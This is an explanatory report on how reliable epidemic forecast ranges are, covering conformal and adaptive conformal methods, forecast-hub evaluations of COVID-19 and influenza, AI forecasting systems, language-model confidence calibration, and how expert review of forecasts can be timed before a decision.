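The governor's undecided choice is hard to put into an interval, so forecasters often produce scenarios. A scenario shows what would follow if stated assumptions held, whether or not anyone believes they will. This differs from a forecast, which is what forecasters expect to happen after taking into account what people will probably do.

Suppose the model predicts 100 beds (75 to 125) if schools close and 180 beds (140 to 220) if they stay open. To turn these scenarios into a forecast, someone has to judge how likely the closure is. If the chance is 50%, the average is 140 beds, although the model doesn't predict 140 for either decision. A 95% interval for the forecast has to run from roughly 80 to 215, much wider than the interval for either scenario.

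Confusing the two can make a good model look bad. If the governor closes the schools because the "schools stay open" scenario projected 180, and the count then reaches only 100, that scenario has not failed, because the schools did not stay open. Only the other scenario can be checked against the count. O'Sullivan and colleagues built their combined model for this kind of comparison. It predicts how restrictions would affect both the epidemic and the economy, so policymakers can explore the consequences of a decision before making it.

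### How forecasters make a range

Forecasters can make a range by running an ensemble, in which they vary the starting conditions, the model's settings or the model itself, and then taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. O'Sullivan and colleagues combined three kinds of epidemic model and report that the combination had at least 50% less error than its individual members. But an ensemble's spread reflects only the differences between its members' results. If every member is built on the assumption that a new strain is mild, the results can be close together and all be wrong.

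Forecasters can also train a model to predict quantiles, such as the number of beds that has a 95% chance of exceeding demand. For this quantile, training penalises the model 9.5 points when demand is 10 beds above the prediction, but only 0.5 points when it is 10 beds below. The average penalty is lowest when about 95% of outcomes fall below the prediction. But the model learns from past data, so a quantile learned in mild winters may be far too low in a severe one.

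The simplest ranges are based on the size of past errors. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* notes that most machine-learning models do not produce their own intervals. It calculates the spread of recent errors and assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). That assumption is doubtful in an epidemic, where a forecast can be too low by far more than it can be too high.

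Hurricane forecasters use past errors too. According to *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025), the US National Hurricane Center draws its cone of uncertainty from circles whose size depends only on the ocean basin and how far ahead the forecast is. Two Atlantic storms therefore get same-sized circles, even if one is much harder to predict.

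### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, but it does not assume they follow a bell curve. It works with any model, including one whose inner workings the agency cannot see. An agency could use it to put a 90% range around its bed forecast.

1. It collects past forecasts that the model did not learn from, together with their outcomes. Say there are 19.
2. It calculates how far off each forecast was, ignoring whether it was too high or too low.
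3. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 18th. Say this error is 45 beds.
4. It adds 45 to the new forecast and subtracts 45 from it. A forecast of 140 gets a range of 95 to 185.

Once the new outcome is known, there will be 20 errors. If the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, which would put the outcome inside the range. The range will therefore contain the outcome at least 90% of the time however bad the model is, although a bad model will have a wide range.

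The same steps can correct learned quantiles. The agency measures how far each past outcome fell outside the model's range, using a negative distance for outcomes inside it. If the 18th smallest of the 19 distances is 15 beds, the agency widens the range by 15 beds at each end. The model can still give a wider range when its inputs suggest a difficult week.

*Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* applied conformal prediction to a hospital's hourly arrivals and measured past errors on the last 14 days of its training data. The 90% ranges contained 91.4% of outcomes and were 15.5 patients wide on average. The 95% ranges contained 94.0% and were 17.8 patients wide.

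The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If the 19 old errors come from a quiet autumn and the new forecast is for the first weeks of a wave, the new error is likely to be the largest of the 20. Statisticians can sometimes repair the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) notes that this can help with covariate shift but not with concept shift.

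Successive forecasts for one hurricane tend to share the same error, so forty forecasts for a single storm provide much less evidence than forty forecasts for different storms. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) notes that the usual exchangeability assumption does not directly cover such cases.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all forecasts, so the ranges can still miss often in the weeks when officials may need them most. If nine weeks in ten are quiet and the ranges cover 95% of outcomes in those weeks, they need to cover only 45% in the remaining weeks to reach 90% overall.

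In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models on a company's supply-chain records from before February 2020, set their ranges using records from February to July, and tested them on later records. The models chose among categories such as shipping conditions, so each "range" was a set of possible answers, intended to include the correct one 90% of the time. On three of the eight tasks, the sets included the correct answer only 12% to 22% of the time, while on another they did so 99.9% of the time. Standard drift tests, including maximum mean discrepancy, detected a change in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which models would fail.

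The three failed models relied heavily on a single input. For at least two of them, that input was a sales document number, and hardly any of the later numbers had appeared in the training data. A careful developer might have left such an input out, so an ordinary hospital model may not fail as badly. Still, setting the ranges on data from the first months of the pandemic did not keep them reliable in the months that followed.

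### Adjusting the range after each miss

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference to deal with drift. The forecaster keeps an error allowance, which is the share of outcomes that the next range may miss, and changes it after each result:

next allowance = current allowance + g × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and g is a step size that the forecaster chooses. With a target of 0.10 and g of 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.045, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.005, which narrows the next range slightly.

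| Results so far | Allowance | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 90% range |
| One miss | 0.055 | 94.5% range |
| Two misses in a row | 0.010 | 99% range |
| Three misses in a row | −0.035 | Unlimited |

A range can't miss less than 0% of outcomes, so when the allowance is negative, the range becomes unlimited, from no beds to any number of beds. An unlimited range always counts as a hit, but each hit raises the allowance by only 0.005, so at least seven forecasts in a row have an unlimited range before the allowance is back at zero. If the agency forecasts weekly, this lasts at least seven weeks, which is most of a wave.

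An agency with a short record of past errors may run out of usable ranges even sooner. By the counting rule above, a 99% range requires at least 99 past errors, or almost two years of weekly forecasts. The agency with 19 past errors would need an unlimited range after the second miss. It could base the range on its largest past error instead, but that error may come from a calmer period.

A smaller g makes the ranges steadier but slower to react. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. At that setting, the allowance falls from 0.10 to below zero after 23 misses in a row. That would take about a month with daily stock prices, which they used for one of their tests, but more than five months with weekly bed forecasts.

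### Why the average can hide the worst weeks

Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target over time, whatever happens to the data. After T forecasts, the difference between the two is at most

(the larger of a and 1 − a, plus g) / (g × T)

where a is the first allowance. In the example above, this equals 19/T. After a year of weekly forecasts, the limit is still 37 percentage points, and it takes more than seven years to fall to 5 points.

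This formula covers both too many misses and too few. An agency worries mainly about too many, and the same proof gives a tighter limit for these of 0.10 × T + 3 misses, or 8 in a year. This limit is useful, but the misses could still come all at once.

Suppose 40 quiet weeks pass without a miss. The allowance rises by 0.005 each week and reaches 0.30, so the agency is issuing 70% ranges. Then a wave begins and every forecast is too low. The range becomes unlimited only after seven misses in a row. Coverage over the 47 weeks is 85%, not far below the 90% target, but officials have no reliable range while hospitals are filling. The unlimited ranges that follow bring the average closer to 90%, but officials can't use them to plan.

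In Gibbs and Candès's tests on stock prices, the adaptive ranges kept their coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed ranges for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years, so a very bad month could go unnoticed. A health agency should also calculate the lowest coverage in any short period, such as ten weeks.

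### What late outcomes do

The agency forecasts three weeks ahead, so it has to wait three weeks to learn from a miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that its delayed version of the method amounts to running several separate allowances in turn. With weekly forecasts and a three-week delay, there are three allowances, each updated only every third week.

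If a wave makes every forecast miss, the agency issues its first three weekly ranges before it knows about any miss. The next three ranges use an allowance of 0.055 and the three after that use 0.010, so the agency gets nine misses before the first unlimited range, instead of three. If nearly complete counts take 50 days from the forecast, as they would with reporting delays like Denmark's, the agency issues seven ranges at each allowance and gets 21 misses over 21 weeks, which is longer than many influenza seasons.

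The agency could react faster by keeping a single allowance and updating it whenever an outcome arrives. With the three-week delay, it would then reach an unlimited range after five misses. But two of those misses would arrive after the allowance had fallen below zero and would push it down to −0.125. It would take 25 hits to bring the allowance back to zero, so the agency would have unlimited ranges for about six months.

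The harm a delay does depends on how long errors persist. If errors one week apart have a correlation of 0.85, and the correlation falls by the same proportion each week, it is 0.61 after three weeks, which still makes an old error a fair guide to the next one. After seven weeks it is 0.32, and the guide is weak. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors lose their predictive value. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well when errors drifted gradually, but less well when conditions switched between distinct states, as they may when a new variant arrives.

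Outcomes may also never arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods for data that change over time usually assume the forecaster learns every true outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) cites recent work on outcomes that arrive only some of the time or contain errors. An agency whose experts can check only a sample of cases would need a method that can handle missing outcomes.

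### Tests on influenza, COVID-19 and storms

*AdaptiveConformal* (2023) tested four later versions of the adaptive method on real influenza forecasts. The forecasts came from 19 models in a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) challenge and predicted the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness one week ahead. The study used the 2010–2011 season to start the methods and tested them on the seasons after that, through 2016–2017. Coverage was always within 10 percentage points of the target.

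The ranges were less useful than this suggests. In 2011–2012, one model's forecasts were too low for much of the season. The methods then widened the range in both directions, which made the lower end unrealistically low. Forecasters can avoid this by adjusting each end separately, so that outcomes above the range raise only the upper end. Feedback also came quickly because these were one-week forecasts, and it would take longer with three-week forecasts.

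In a simulation where outcomes suddenly became more variable, two of the four methods gave ranges that contained too few of the outcomes. The researchers had chosen some of the settings using data from before the change. An agency preparing for an emergency has to do the same, since it has no data from the emergency yet.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) changed the method to adjust the width of the range directly. Suppose the range is 50 beds either side of the forecast, the target is 90% coverage and the step is 20 beds. Each miss then adds 18 beds to each side, and each hit removes 2. After three misses in a row, the range extends 104 beds either side, which is very wide but still gives a planner finite limits.

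Their full method also predicts how large the next error will be. They tested it on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from the ensemble that the CDC used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–2021, the ensemble's 80% ranges missed the outcome in 8 weeks out of 10. With the method's correction, the ranges missed it in 3 out of 10. Most models in the ensemble ignored links between states, but the correction could learn from the ensemble's earlier errors in other states.

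This is encouraging because the method caught most of a failure that was under way. But the researchers tested it on a past wave and set some of its constants by judgement, so the result does not show how well an agency would have chosen those constants in November 2020. They also warn that predicting errors can make ranges worse when the errors follow no pattern.

*Meteorologically-Informed Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) varies the confidence level with the stage of the storm and reports more reliable ranges during rapid intensification. A method like this can adjust its range before a storm's intensity falls outside it, provided that the forecaster can recognise the dangerous stage in time.

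Adaptive methods cannot make up for a poor forecast, because they can reach the right coverage only by widening the range. In Lee's supply-chain test, adaptive conformal inference raised coverage on the three failed tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points, but on one of them the ranges grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. A range that wide is a sign that the agency should repair the model or use its fallback.

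### How sure is a language model?

A language model gives no prediction interval for the sentences it writes, but there are several ways to measure its confidence. The simplest is to ask the model for both an answer and the probability that the answer is right. This works with any product, although the stated probability is also generated text and may depend on the wording of the request.

Developers can also use token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next one. If a question has four lettered options, the developer can read off the probability of each letter. Many commercial suppliers don't give customers access to these numbers. The probabilities are also harder to interpret for a whole paragraph, because the model can express the same fact in many ways and the probability is divided among them.

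A third option is to ask the model the same question many times. If 18 of 20 answers agree, the confidence is 90%. This takes 20 times as much computing, and it measures only consistency, so a model that misreads a table the same way every time will get a confidence of 100%.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets 0.1875.

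| Model or person tested | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 0.117 |
| Random guesser who always says 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, but they were not necessarily all badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21. No perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did, must have been miscalibrated. It was also one of the newer models in the test, so an agency can't assume that an update will improve calibration.

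Small models, which an agency might run on its own computers to protect patient data, may be worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Token probabilities distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones much better.

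Even capable models may have trouble judging whether they can solve hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, so they could help someone decide which answers to check first, but they may still have been badly calibrated.

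None of these tests involved situation reports, where it may also be unclear what the confidence refers to. If a language model writes that the region will need 140 beds and gives its confidence as 95%, that may be the chance that it copied the number correctly. A governor could easily read it as a 95% chance that the region will need 140 beds. The agency should take the report's range from the forecasting model and use the language model's confidence only to decide which sentences to check.

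An agency can test a model's stated confidence on its own reports. Suppose experts check 200 randomly chosen statements that the model made with 95% confidence, and find that 170 of them, or 85%, are correct. Errors are then three times as common as the stated confidence implies. The agency would have to repeat the check when a new disease appears.

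## How reliable have epidemic forecasts been while the epidemic was running?

Researchers usually test methods for making forecast ranges on epidemics that are already over. A harder test is to publish a forecast before anyone knows the outcome and score it afterwards, as forecasters have done for influenza in the United States since the 2013–14 season and for COVID-19 since 2020. Their combined forecasts usually did better than assuming next week would be like this one. But when an epidemic was growing or shrinking quickly, far too many outcomes fell outside the ranges.

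### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many independent teams. Each week, the organisers ask every team for the same quantities, such as the number of new cases one to four weeks ahead. All the teams use the same file format, and they submit before a deadline so that nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) describe one such hub in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Its teams used data up to Monday and normally had until 3 p.m. on Tuesday to submit.

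A full forecast consists of quantiles, usually 23 of them. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the two ends of a 95% interval.

The organisers combine the forecasts into an ensemble, often by taking the median of the teams' values for each quantile. If five teams give 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,500 and 4,000 cases as their 97.5% quantile, the ensemble's quantile is 1,300, whereas the average would be 1,820. Using the median prevents one extreme forecast from distorting the ensemble, but it would also keep the fifth team's high forecast from raising the ensemble's quantile if that team alone had noticed a coming surge.

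The organisers compare every model with a simple baseline, which predicts that each coming week will have as many cases as the most recent one. The baseline bases its prediction range on past week-to-week changes in the count.

A team could improve its average score by not submitting forecasts in weeks that were hard to predict. The German and Polish hub discouraged this by giving a missing forecast the worst score that any other team received for the same target. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, a study of the CDC's influenza hub, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) left out teams that had submitted less than 75% of the requested forecasts.

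### Scoring a range

Coverage takes no account of how wide the ranges are. The interval score counts both width and misses:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is the share of outcomes it may miss. The distance d is how far outside the interval the outcome fell, or zero if it fell inside. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. Lower scores are better.

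Suppose a team's 95% interval is 800 to 1,200 cases, and the count turns out to be 1,500. The interval is 400 wide and the count is 300 above it, so the score is 400 + 40 × 300, or 12,400. Another team's interval of 500 to 1,600 contains the count, so its score is just its width, 1,100. If the count had been 1,000, the narrow interval would have had the better, lower score, 400 against 1,100. The narrow interval therefore scores 700 points better when both intervals contain the count and 11,300 points worse in a week like this one, so it is the better choice only if such weeks are rarer than about one in 17.

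The multiplier of 40 encourages teams to report the range they actually believe, much as unequal penalties train a model to predict quantiles. Raising the upper end by one case adds one point for width but removes 40 penalty points if the outcome is higher still. A team therefore expects its best score when it thinks the outcome has a one in 40 (2.5%) chance of falling above the range and the same chance of falling below it.

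The weighted interval score combines the scores of several intervals. The scorer multiplies each interval score by α/2, sums the results, adds half the distance between the outcome and the median forecast, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. Suppose the first team also gave a median of 1,000 and a 50% interval of 930 to 1,070.

| Part of the forecast | Calculation | Contribution |
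|---|---|---|
| Median of 1,000 | 0.5 × 500 | 250 |
| 50% interval, 930 to 1,070 | 0.25 × (140 + 4 × 430) | 465 |
| 95% interval, 800 to 1,200 | 0.025 × 12,400 | 310 |

The total is 1,025, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a score of 410. A team that gave only the number 1,000, as if it were certain, would have scored 500, so even these narrow ranges improved the score. Hubs often divide a model's score by the baseline's, so a relative score below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

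### American case forecasts in 2020 and 2021

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases from 24 teams. Many of the forecasters also co-wrote the paper. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it nationally. Forecasts were generally worse for counties, where they could have been most useful.

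Nearly all the prediction intervals were too narrow. Some models' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36%. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels. It combined three machine-learning models, whose weights its team set by hand every week. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model's record doesn't cover the Delta and Omicron waves.

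The hub's ensemble was among the most reliable forecasts, but it still failed when cases changed quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories, even one week ahead. In January 2021 it missed a large fall in national cases. Most models predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. Teams most often predicted an increase for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

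We would expect any method that extends a recent trend to miss a change in that trend until new data reflect it. Only three of the 26 models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams in periods of growth and decline because its ranges were wider.

Late data do not seem to be the main cause. When Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks whose counts had later changed, their results were essentially the same. A more likely cause is that cases are themselves an early sign of an epidemic, so forecasters have no clear earlier signal of a rise. Death forecasts did better overall, probably in part because reported cases gave advance warning, but they could still fail badly, as the ensemble's death forecasts for California did that winter.

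The CDC posted the ensemble's case forecasts on its website from 6 August 2020 and stopped in December 2021, after repeated periods in which too few case counts fell within the forecast intervals. In the last set it posted, the count fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks. This was 13 months after the failure of November 2020, which the evaluation running at the time had detected. Because the forecasts covered more than 50 states and territories, one week of outcomes was enough to show that the intervals were too narrow.

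Continuing to publish the forecasts was defensible, since the ensemble beat the baseline overall and its coverage was better between waves. But most outcomes fell outside the 95% ranges that readers saw in November 2020, and readers had no reason to expect that. An agency could print the ensemble's coverage over the last few weeks beside each new forecast.

### Ten weeks in Germany and Poland

Bracher and colleagues registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose a measure afterwards to make the forecasts look good. The study ran until 19 December, covered the second wave in both countries and included forecasts from 13 teams. The table shows how often the main ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome.

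| Forecast | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Cases, Poland | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Deaths, Germany | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Deaths, Poland | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |

These are small numbers. If the intervals really had 95% coverage and the weeks were independent, three or more misses in nine would happen less than 1% of the time. But errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be correlated, so the Polish result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it would be if the weeks were independent. In forecasts of cases, almost no model clearly beat the baseline more than one or two weeks ahead.

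Events not captured in a model's data can make its forecasts wrong. In early November, a partial lockdown and a change in testing flattened the German case curve, but many models kept predicting growth. The organisers removed case forecasts beyond two weeks from the default view of their dashboard because they decided that these depended too much on measures governments had not yet chosen.

Several models forecast too few deaths in Germany. They predicted that deaths would level off because total cases had, but cases were still rising among the oldest people, who were most likely to die. Most models took no account of age. In Poland, the authorities added 22,000 old cases to the record on 24 November, and only two teams, both based in Poland, adjusted for this.

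### Influenza and the human-judgement entry

Since the 2021–22 season, FluSight has asked teams to forecast weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The ensemble ranked second among the models in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. The table gives the average coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories, as reported in the paper's discussion section. The averages in the results section differ by up to 0.4 percentage points.

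| Season | Average, one week ahead | Average, four weeks ahead | Lowest week, one week ahead | Lowest week, four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.61% | 83.74% | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 85.69% | 77.85% | 29% | 15% |

Average coverage in the two seasons differed by only a few points, but coverage in the worst weeks differed much more. One-week coverage was lowest in late November 2022, when admissions were rising towards a peak of 26,600 a week. The ensemble did well in most other weeks. Its four-week intervals reached 90% coverage in 61% of weeks in 2022–23, compared with 39% the season before. Their average coverage was still lower because the misses were concentrated in a few weeks.

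In 2022–23, 83% of updates to the admission counts changed a state's figure by fewer than ten, so revisions are unlikely to explain much of the failure. Mathis and colleagues suggest that a lack of comparable past data contributed, since hospitals had been required to report these admissions only since February 2022.

One entry, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, did better during the steep rise. It was the only one whose 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes from October 2022 to January 2023, though it did not submit enough forecasts to qualify for the full-season evaluation. This is encouraging for human judgement, but coverage alone cannot show whether the intervals were narrow enough to be useful. The entry may have done well because people deliberately gave wide intervals in a season that had started unusually early, which would be sensible but would not require any skill at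 predicting the peak.

The German and Polish hub included EpiExpert, which averaged predictions that experts and non-experts entered in a web application. For German cases two weeks ahead, EpiExpert had a better weighted interval score than the ensemble (22,157 compared with 25,017) because its central predictions were closer. But its 95% intervals contained only three of nine outcomes, so people who can anticipate the effect of a lockdown may still be far too confident in their forecasts.

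In 2022–23, FluSight also added an easier, experimental forecast in which teams give the probabilities that admissions will rise or fall, rather than predicting how many there will be. An official may be able to act on a reliable warning of a rise even if nobody can predict its size.

### General time-series models

Machine-learning models had mixed results in these hubs, and in FluSight they were among both the better and the worse entries. Some newer systems are meant to forecast a disease with little work by specialists. One kind, the general time-series model, learns from millions of series on many subjects and can then continue a series that wasn't in its training data.

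In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's forecasting model of the same name on respiratory illness in 31 European countries. They compared it with the ensemble from RespiCast, the European forecasting hub, over 67 past forecast windows between October 2024 and January 2026. Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons. It did better still when it forecast the countries together, which let it use a rise in one country to predict a rise in another.

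Chronos-2 produces a forecast for 100 series in about a second, so an agency could easily add it to an ensemble. But the 67 windows cover only one full winter and part of another, so they provide much less evidence than 67 independent tests would. The comparison is fair only if Chronos-2, like the hub's teams, received the figures as they stood on each date.

In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested how well a range of models forecast American influenza one to four weeks ahead, using the data as it stood on each forecast date. Models designed for numbers did better than those adapted from language models. The best version of PatchTST, a numerical model, had an average squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.68 for the best of the older Chronos models and 0.72 for TimeLLM, which is built on a language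 model. The researchers' own combination of several models had the lowest error, 0.38.

The comparison was not entirely equal, because in the researchers' separate one-week test, PatchTST had trained on influenza data and the Chronos models had not. Training on influenza data reduced TimeLLM's error in that test from 10.4 to 0.34, so it might have helped Chronos too. All the models gave single numbers, so the study cannot show whether any of them would produce reliable ranges.

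### How revised data can make a forecast look better

Bracher and colleagues warned in 2021 that tests on past data often make forecasts look too good. One reason is that early counts are later revised. Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for the latest week, later corrects this to 160, and has 170 the following week. A team working live has only the first count and might forecast 110. A program tested a year later on the corrected data is given 160 and might forecast 170. The program looks far more accurate only because it had the corrected count.

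This probably happened to a Google AI system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025). A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system scores it on data, then repeatedly generates and tests new versions. Nine of the programs did worse than the COVID-19 hub's baseline, but the system's main forecasts of hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season had an average weighted interval score of 25.9, which was 11% better than the CDC hub ensemble's 29.1.

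In August 2026, Johannes Bracher, who led the German and Polish study, and Sebastian Funk re-analysed these forecasts in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. They sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google system's advantage over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
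| Up to 1% | 20% | None |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 10% |
| More than 25% | 18% | 31% |

The advantage was greatest where the ensemble's figures were most misleading, and it disappeared where they were hardly revised. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28%, and reports are especially prone to revision around holidays.

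Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains almost all of the gain. The table strongly supports this conclusion but does not quite prove it, because the advantage does not grow steadily with the size of the revision, and weeks with large revisions may differ in other ways. Rerunning the same programs on the figures as they stood each week would settle the question. An agency that wants to test a system this way needs to save a dated copy of its data every week, because it may not be able to reconstruct the old figures later.

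### What a live test adds

Google's researchers then entered a revised version of their system in the hubs during the 2025–26 season, submitting forecasts in real time. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leader boards for all three diseases that it forecast. This is much stronger evidence than the test on past data, because the figures being forecast did not exist yet and so could not have leaked into the system.

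The live result does not confirm the earlier claim, because the revised version combines several programs, whereas the original selected one. Bracher and Funk also point out that relative performance can change substantially over time, so a second season would be informative. A system can top a leaderboard even if its ranges are unreliable. For example, the American COVID-19 ensemble was one of the best forecasts of its time, but its 95% intervals missed most outcomes at the start of a wave.

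### Autonomous agents

The most ambitious systems also decide what to forecast and how. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a program in which a language model plans the work and uses other software to do it. The agent checks official sources for new data on more than 50 diseases, chooses a method, makes a forecast and writes a report with a risk level. The researchers report that its forecasts were on average 9.68% better than those of the strongest competing systems on Chinese data and 14.04% better on American data.

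When there is enough past data, EpiGuard tests more than 30 forecasting models on the most recent weeks and uses the one with the smallest squared error. This may work badly at the start of a wave, because if the last four weeks were flat, the method is likely to pick a model that predicts another flat month. It also compares only single-number forecasts, so it does not test whether a model's uncertainty ranges are reliable.

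EpiGuard's risk levels could produce many alarms. It rates a disease "critical" if the latest count is in the top tenth of past counts or if the forecast exceeds the past maximum. If next year resembles earlier years, about five weeks will be critical based on the latest count alone. "Warning" starts at the top quarter of past counts and "watch" starts at the median, so about half of all weeks will have an alert, and forecasts can only add more.

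EpiGuard makes no numerical forecast for a disease with little or no recorded history. Instead, its language model assigns a risk level based on official reports and any counts that exist. The reported forecasting gains therefore do not apply to new diseases, for which early warning might be most valuable.

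## Which outputs should experts review, and when?

Epidemic forecasts have failed most often when cases were rising or falling fast, and experts have little time to check them then. An agency that issues a few forecasts a day can have its experts discuss each one, as long as they finish before the decision. A hospital's model may score hundreds of patients a day, far more than its doctors can check, so the hospital needs rules for choosing which scores they see.

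### Working back from the decision

Suppose that, in the invented example of the bed forecast, the governor will decide at 5 p.m. on Monday whether to move patients out of the northern region. The health department can set its timetable by working backwards from that deadline.

| Step | Time on Monday | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 5 p.m. | The governor decides |
| Reading | 4 to 5 p.m. | Her staff read the advice and ask questions |
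| Written advice | 3 to 4 p.m. | An official writes one page with the forecast, its range and any doubts |
| Expert discussion | 1:30 to 3 p.m. | Experts accept the forecast, correct it or hold it back |
| Checks | 12:30 to 1:30 p.m. | An analyst compares the inputs and results with last week's |
| Model run | 10:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. | The model runs, with time for one rerun |
| Data cut-off | 10:30 a.m. | The department stops waiting for hospitals' counts |

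If three hospitals have not reported by 10:30, waiting until noon would take as long as the whole expert discussion. It is probably better to run the model without their counts and tell the experts which ones are missing. The department should also agree beforehand which step to shorten when something goes wrong, because otherwise it will usually shorten the discussion.

The experts should spend most of their 90 minutes on the region where a correction is most likely to change the governor's decision. The northern forecast is 140 beds, with a range of 90 to 210. If the north has 150 beds, even a small correction could change the decision. If the southern forecast is 60 beds and the south has 200, only a huge error would matter, so a quick check of the southern data is enough.

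### How the UK's modelling group reached agreement

The UK's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, worked to deadlines like these for about two years. It is the operational part of the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling (SPI-M). Its members are mainly academics, and a secretariat of civil servants supports them. It reports to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which considers modelling alongside other evidence and advises the government. According to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, SPI-M-O first met about COVID-19 on 27 January 2020, met at least weekly that year and grew to around 50 modellers.

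SPI-M's *Short-term Forecasting* (2020), a draft dated 6 April, proposed a timetable for 14-day forecasts of hospital beds and deaths. Teams would submit results by midnight on Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday. The next day, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory would combine them, and a working group of modellers would check and sign off each forecast. The Cabinet Office, the health service and other bodies would approve the process and any significant change to it, but not each forecast, to avoid three rounds of approval a week. The government's page for an earlier draft, SPI-M-O's *COVID-19 short-term forecasting* (2020), says the process eventually adopted differed from the one in that draft.

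Reviewers needed to know the weaknesses of the data. Hospitals reported quickly each day, and nobody revised the dataset afterwards. SPI-M's *Short-term forecasts* (2020) explains that hospital trusts corrected any errors they found in the following day's figures. If a trust left out ten admissions on Tuesday and added them on Wednesday, the record would permanently show a dip and then a jump, which a modeller might mistake for a real rise.

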